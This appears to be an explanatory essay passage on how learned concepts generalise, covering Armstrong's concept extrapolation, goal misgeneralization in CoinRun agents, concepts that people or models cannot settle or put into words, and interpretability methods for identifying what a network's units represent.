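Most people would ignore grue, but some rival concepts are much more reasonable. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, gives an example in *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a 2022 episode of the podcast AXRP. A system learns to recognise happiness from pictures in which every smiling face has the word "happy" written on it and every unsmiling face has the word "sad". The expression and the text sort the examples equally well. Later the system can change the text, and it encounters unsmiling faces with "happy" written on them.

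Armstrong calls this breakdown model splintering, because features that used to occur together no longer do. His proposed remedy is concept extrapolation. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) defines this as safely extending a concept, feature or goal from one context to a more general one. More pictures of the original kind would not help, because the text and the expression always match in them. The system should instead detect that the features have separated, form a candidate concept for each, and get more information about which one people meant. One yes-or-no answer is enough to choose between two candidates, and four answers can distinguish 16.

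Knowing which candidates to form is harder. In another of Armstrong's examples, each image has two handwritten digits, one above the other. Images with two 0s are labelled "zero", and those with two 1s are labelled "one". People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a learner could also use any single stroke, such as the upper left curve of the top 0. Unlabelled images narrow the choice. If many of them show a 0 above a 1, the learner can tell that the top and bottom digits vary separately while the strokes within each digit stay together.

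Researchers have tested these ideas in CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character has to collect a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the end of the level. A little variety in training can prevent this. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins placed anywhere in the rightmost fifth of a level later found coins placed anywhere in the level.

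Armstrong's group tried the harder case, in which the rewarded levels never separate the coin from the end of the level. In *CoinRun* (2023), their agent trained on the usual levels and then explored new ones without information about rewards. It formed two candidate rewards and used one extra bit of information to choose between them. It then went back for the coin where an ordinary agent stayed stuck. The researchers also tested a "prudent" version that didn't get the extra bit and maximised the average of the two rewards.

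*Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) applies the same approach to classifiers. The method learns several possible meanings of the training labels, then uses a few extra labels to choose one. It did much better than earlier methods when the training labels fit more than one meaning, but it also needs unlabelled examples from the new setting.

These results are encouraging for problems with a few easily named features, but other problems would be harder. Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, asks about a system that has learned that he wants a high bank balance. Perhaps he wants it high only until the record of Bitcoin transactions reaches a certain length, and low after that. Once the record is that long, the two candidate goals are opposites, so averaging them gives the system no guidance. Armstrong replies that a learner should ignore sudden reversals like grue unless there is evidence for them.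 This is sensible, but it again relies on a built-in preference for simple continuations.

New possibilities may also lie outside all the examples, labelled or not. *Communicating concepts in value learning*, a forum post, suggests that a learner should store its examples and reinterpret them whenever its understanding of the world changes. A commenter objects by imagining an extremely capable engineering system that has studied millions of good and bad burritos. A burrito containing a microscopic self-copying machine might still look more like the good ones, because nobody has ever built such a machine, so none of the bad burritos contains one. The post's author suggests letting the system observe what happens to people who eat burritos, which would at least give it evidence about why some are bad.

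Armstrong says that no theory shows that concept extrapolation must succeed or that it must fail. People face the same problem when their knowledge changes. For example, the old idea of temperature split into two modern ones, a quantity in physics and the feeling of being hot or cold. Nothing in the earlier use of the word determined which of them should be called temperature.

### When more labels cannot give an answer

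In these cases, someone could tell the learner whether they meant the smile or the text. Sometimes no such answer exists yet. On AXRP, Armstrong gives the example of how many human lives the *Mona Lisa* is worth. He says the question has no defined answer for people who have never worked out a view, so asking them would not uncover one.

If an object in a photograph is partly hidden and judges disagree about whether it is a chair, a second photograph might settle the matter. But if they can see a bookend clearly and still disagree about whether it is furniture, another photograph would not help. Asking more people would only measure the split more precisely.

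Disagreement alone doesn't prove that a question has no answer. Some judges may be careless or badly informed, and occasional mistakes only slow down the search for a boundary that exists. Others may have different meanings in mind. The correct answer can also differ from person to person. For example, people's ratings of how much a joke makes them laugh agree very little, but each person may still know whether they laughed.

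Researchers can test these explanations by giving judges better information, agreeing on a definition and asking again later. If careful judges still disagree and often reverse their own answers, the case may have no answer. Even if Williamson is right that vague words have hidden boundaries, nobody could find them by collecting labels.

In practice, we can instead ask what share of people would call the bookend furniture, or decide on a definition, as astronomers did for planets. People face these limits as much as networks do, because the judgments that people give the network are already uncertain.

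### Concepts that are hard to put into words

If examples don't settle what a concept covers, people can try to put it into words, but this may also fail for some concepts. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein asked why we can't describe the aroma of coffee. Spangher and colleagues looked for a similar limit in language models, using 1,270 concepts from areas such as humour, creative writing and peer review. Most were qualities of a text, such as concise wording.

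Their experiment works like this:

1. One model, the transmitter, follows a prompt such as "does this joke end with a surprise?" and labels a set of texts.
2. A second model, the receiver, sees the labelled texts and writes a prompt that might have produced the labels.
3. The transmitter labels new texts using each prompt, and the researchers measure how much the two sets of labels have in common.

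The measure is mutual information, in bits. If half the labels in each set are "yes", identical sets share 1 bit, sets that agree on 90% of texts share about 0.53 bits, and unrelated sets share none.

Spangher and colleagues repeated this with 14 models of 1.2 to 73 billion parameters, searched for the best prompts for each concept, and plotted the results against the models' general ability. They call a concept bounded if its curve levels off and even the upper estimate of its ceiling is below the level the three best models reached when transmitting simple rules, such as whether a text contains a question mark. Models may transmit a bounded concept in part, but better models of the same kind are not expected to transmit it as well as a simple rule.

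Only 65 of the 1,270 concepts (about 5%) were bounded, while 321 had already reached the required level and 884 were still improving. GPT-5.6, which is far more capable than the 14 models, also fell short of the reference level on all 65.

Spangher and colleagues link the bounded concepts to identity and social groups, as with comic voice or a community's private jokes. The link is statistically detectable but weak, since only 23% of the bounded concepts were in that category. Another 15% involved features beyond the text, and most were in neither category.

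The experiment gives little support for the idea that examples can succeed where descriptions fail. Adding four labelled examples to the descriptions of 449 concepts raised the amount transmitted by only 0.006 bits in two larger models and slightly lowered it in three smaller ones. Only four concepts improved clearly in both of the larger models, about as many as chance would produce. Giving the receiver 90 labelled texts instead of 30 didn't help with the bounded concepts either. Because neither method worked for the most part, the study does not show that models can learn these concepts from examples but not state them.

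People seem to share many of the bounded concepts. The researchers found earlier studies of human agreement for 37 of the 65. Agreement was high for eight concepts, moderate for 20 and low for nine. For example, trained judges agreed well about whether a television scene was a parody, but poorly about whether a joke's premise was original.

Conversely, people agreed poorly on 53% of the 679 concepts that models transmitted well or increasingly well. The comparison is rough, because human judges usually receive the same instructions, and often training, before they label anything. The receiving model had to work out the instructions from the labels, which is harder. A fairer test would ask people to work out the instructions from labels too.

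Spangher and colleagues say that their limits apply only to the classes of models they studied. They searched for prompts built from short pieces, so they could have missed one that works through its tone or persona. Their measure can also give a wrong rule a high score if the receiver reproduces it consistently. About one in eight concepts had less than a 60% chance of ending up in the same group when they resampled the data.

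The best reply is therefore that a different kind of model, or a different way of learning, might overcome these limits. Until then, we can't assume that a longer definition will capture a concept, because long chains of repairs have shown that a definition can grow without becoming more accurate. People also struggle to put some concepts into words, but the evidence suggests that these are not always the ones models struggle with.

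### Identifying a network's concept from its examples

Engineers can also look inside a network instead of judging it by its answers. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, argues that this inspection has the same problem as learning from examples. A set of instances shows some of the things a concept covers, but many meanings fit the same set.

Räz considers three common methods:

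- Network dissection finds the parts of images that activate a unit most strongly and matches them with a fixed list of labelled concepts. If the right concept isn't on the list, the method can't find it.
- Feature visualisation generates an image that activates a unit as strongly as possible. A person still has to decide what the image shows.
- Testing with concept activation vectors starts from examples that a user chooses, such as pictures of stripes, and random pictures for contrast. It finds the direction in feature space that best separates them, then measures how strongly that direction affects a class.

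Researchers using network dissection reported that a network trained to recognise places such as airfields and hangars had learned the concept of an airplane. Räz points out that the network may instead have learned to detect shiny tubes with horizontal bars. Every picture that activates the network's airplane unit could fit both descriptions.

Räz suggests using several independent methods, since we can be more confident in a concept if they all find it. This protects against the weaknesses of any single method, but it helps less if all the methods use pictures in which planes are shiny tubes, because they could then all find the wrong concept.

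He also suggests creating artificial datasets with labels for intermediate features, such as body parts and textures, as well as for the final classes. An engineer could include shiny tubes that are not planes and planes that are neither shiny nor tubular. Like moving the coin in CoinRun, this separates features that ordinary examples keep together. But the tests can only separate features that someone has thought of, and networks may use some that people have no word for. Freiesleben concludes that networks probably learn a mixture of human and non-human concepts.

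Freiesleben also asks for more than a match between a unit and a set of pictures. If part of a network represents a concept, removing or altering that part should change how the network uses the concept. If switching off the supposed airplane unit makes the network worse at recognising hangars, the unit matters to that task. But switching off a detector for shiny tubes might have the same effect, so this test also needs pictures that show airplanes without shiny tubes, or shiny tubes without airplanes.

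The philosopher W. V. O. Quine originally raised this problem about people, since we have to work out what others mean from a limited sample of what they say and do. Networks are easier to study in practice, because an engineer can test one on millions of specially made images and switch off its parts one at a time, which nobody can do with a human judge.
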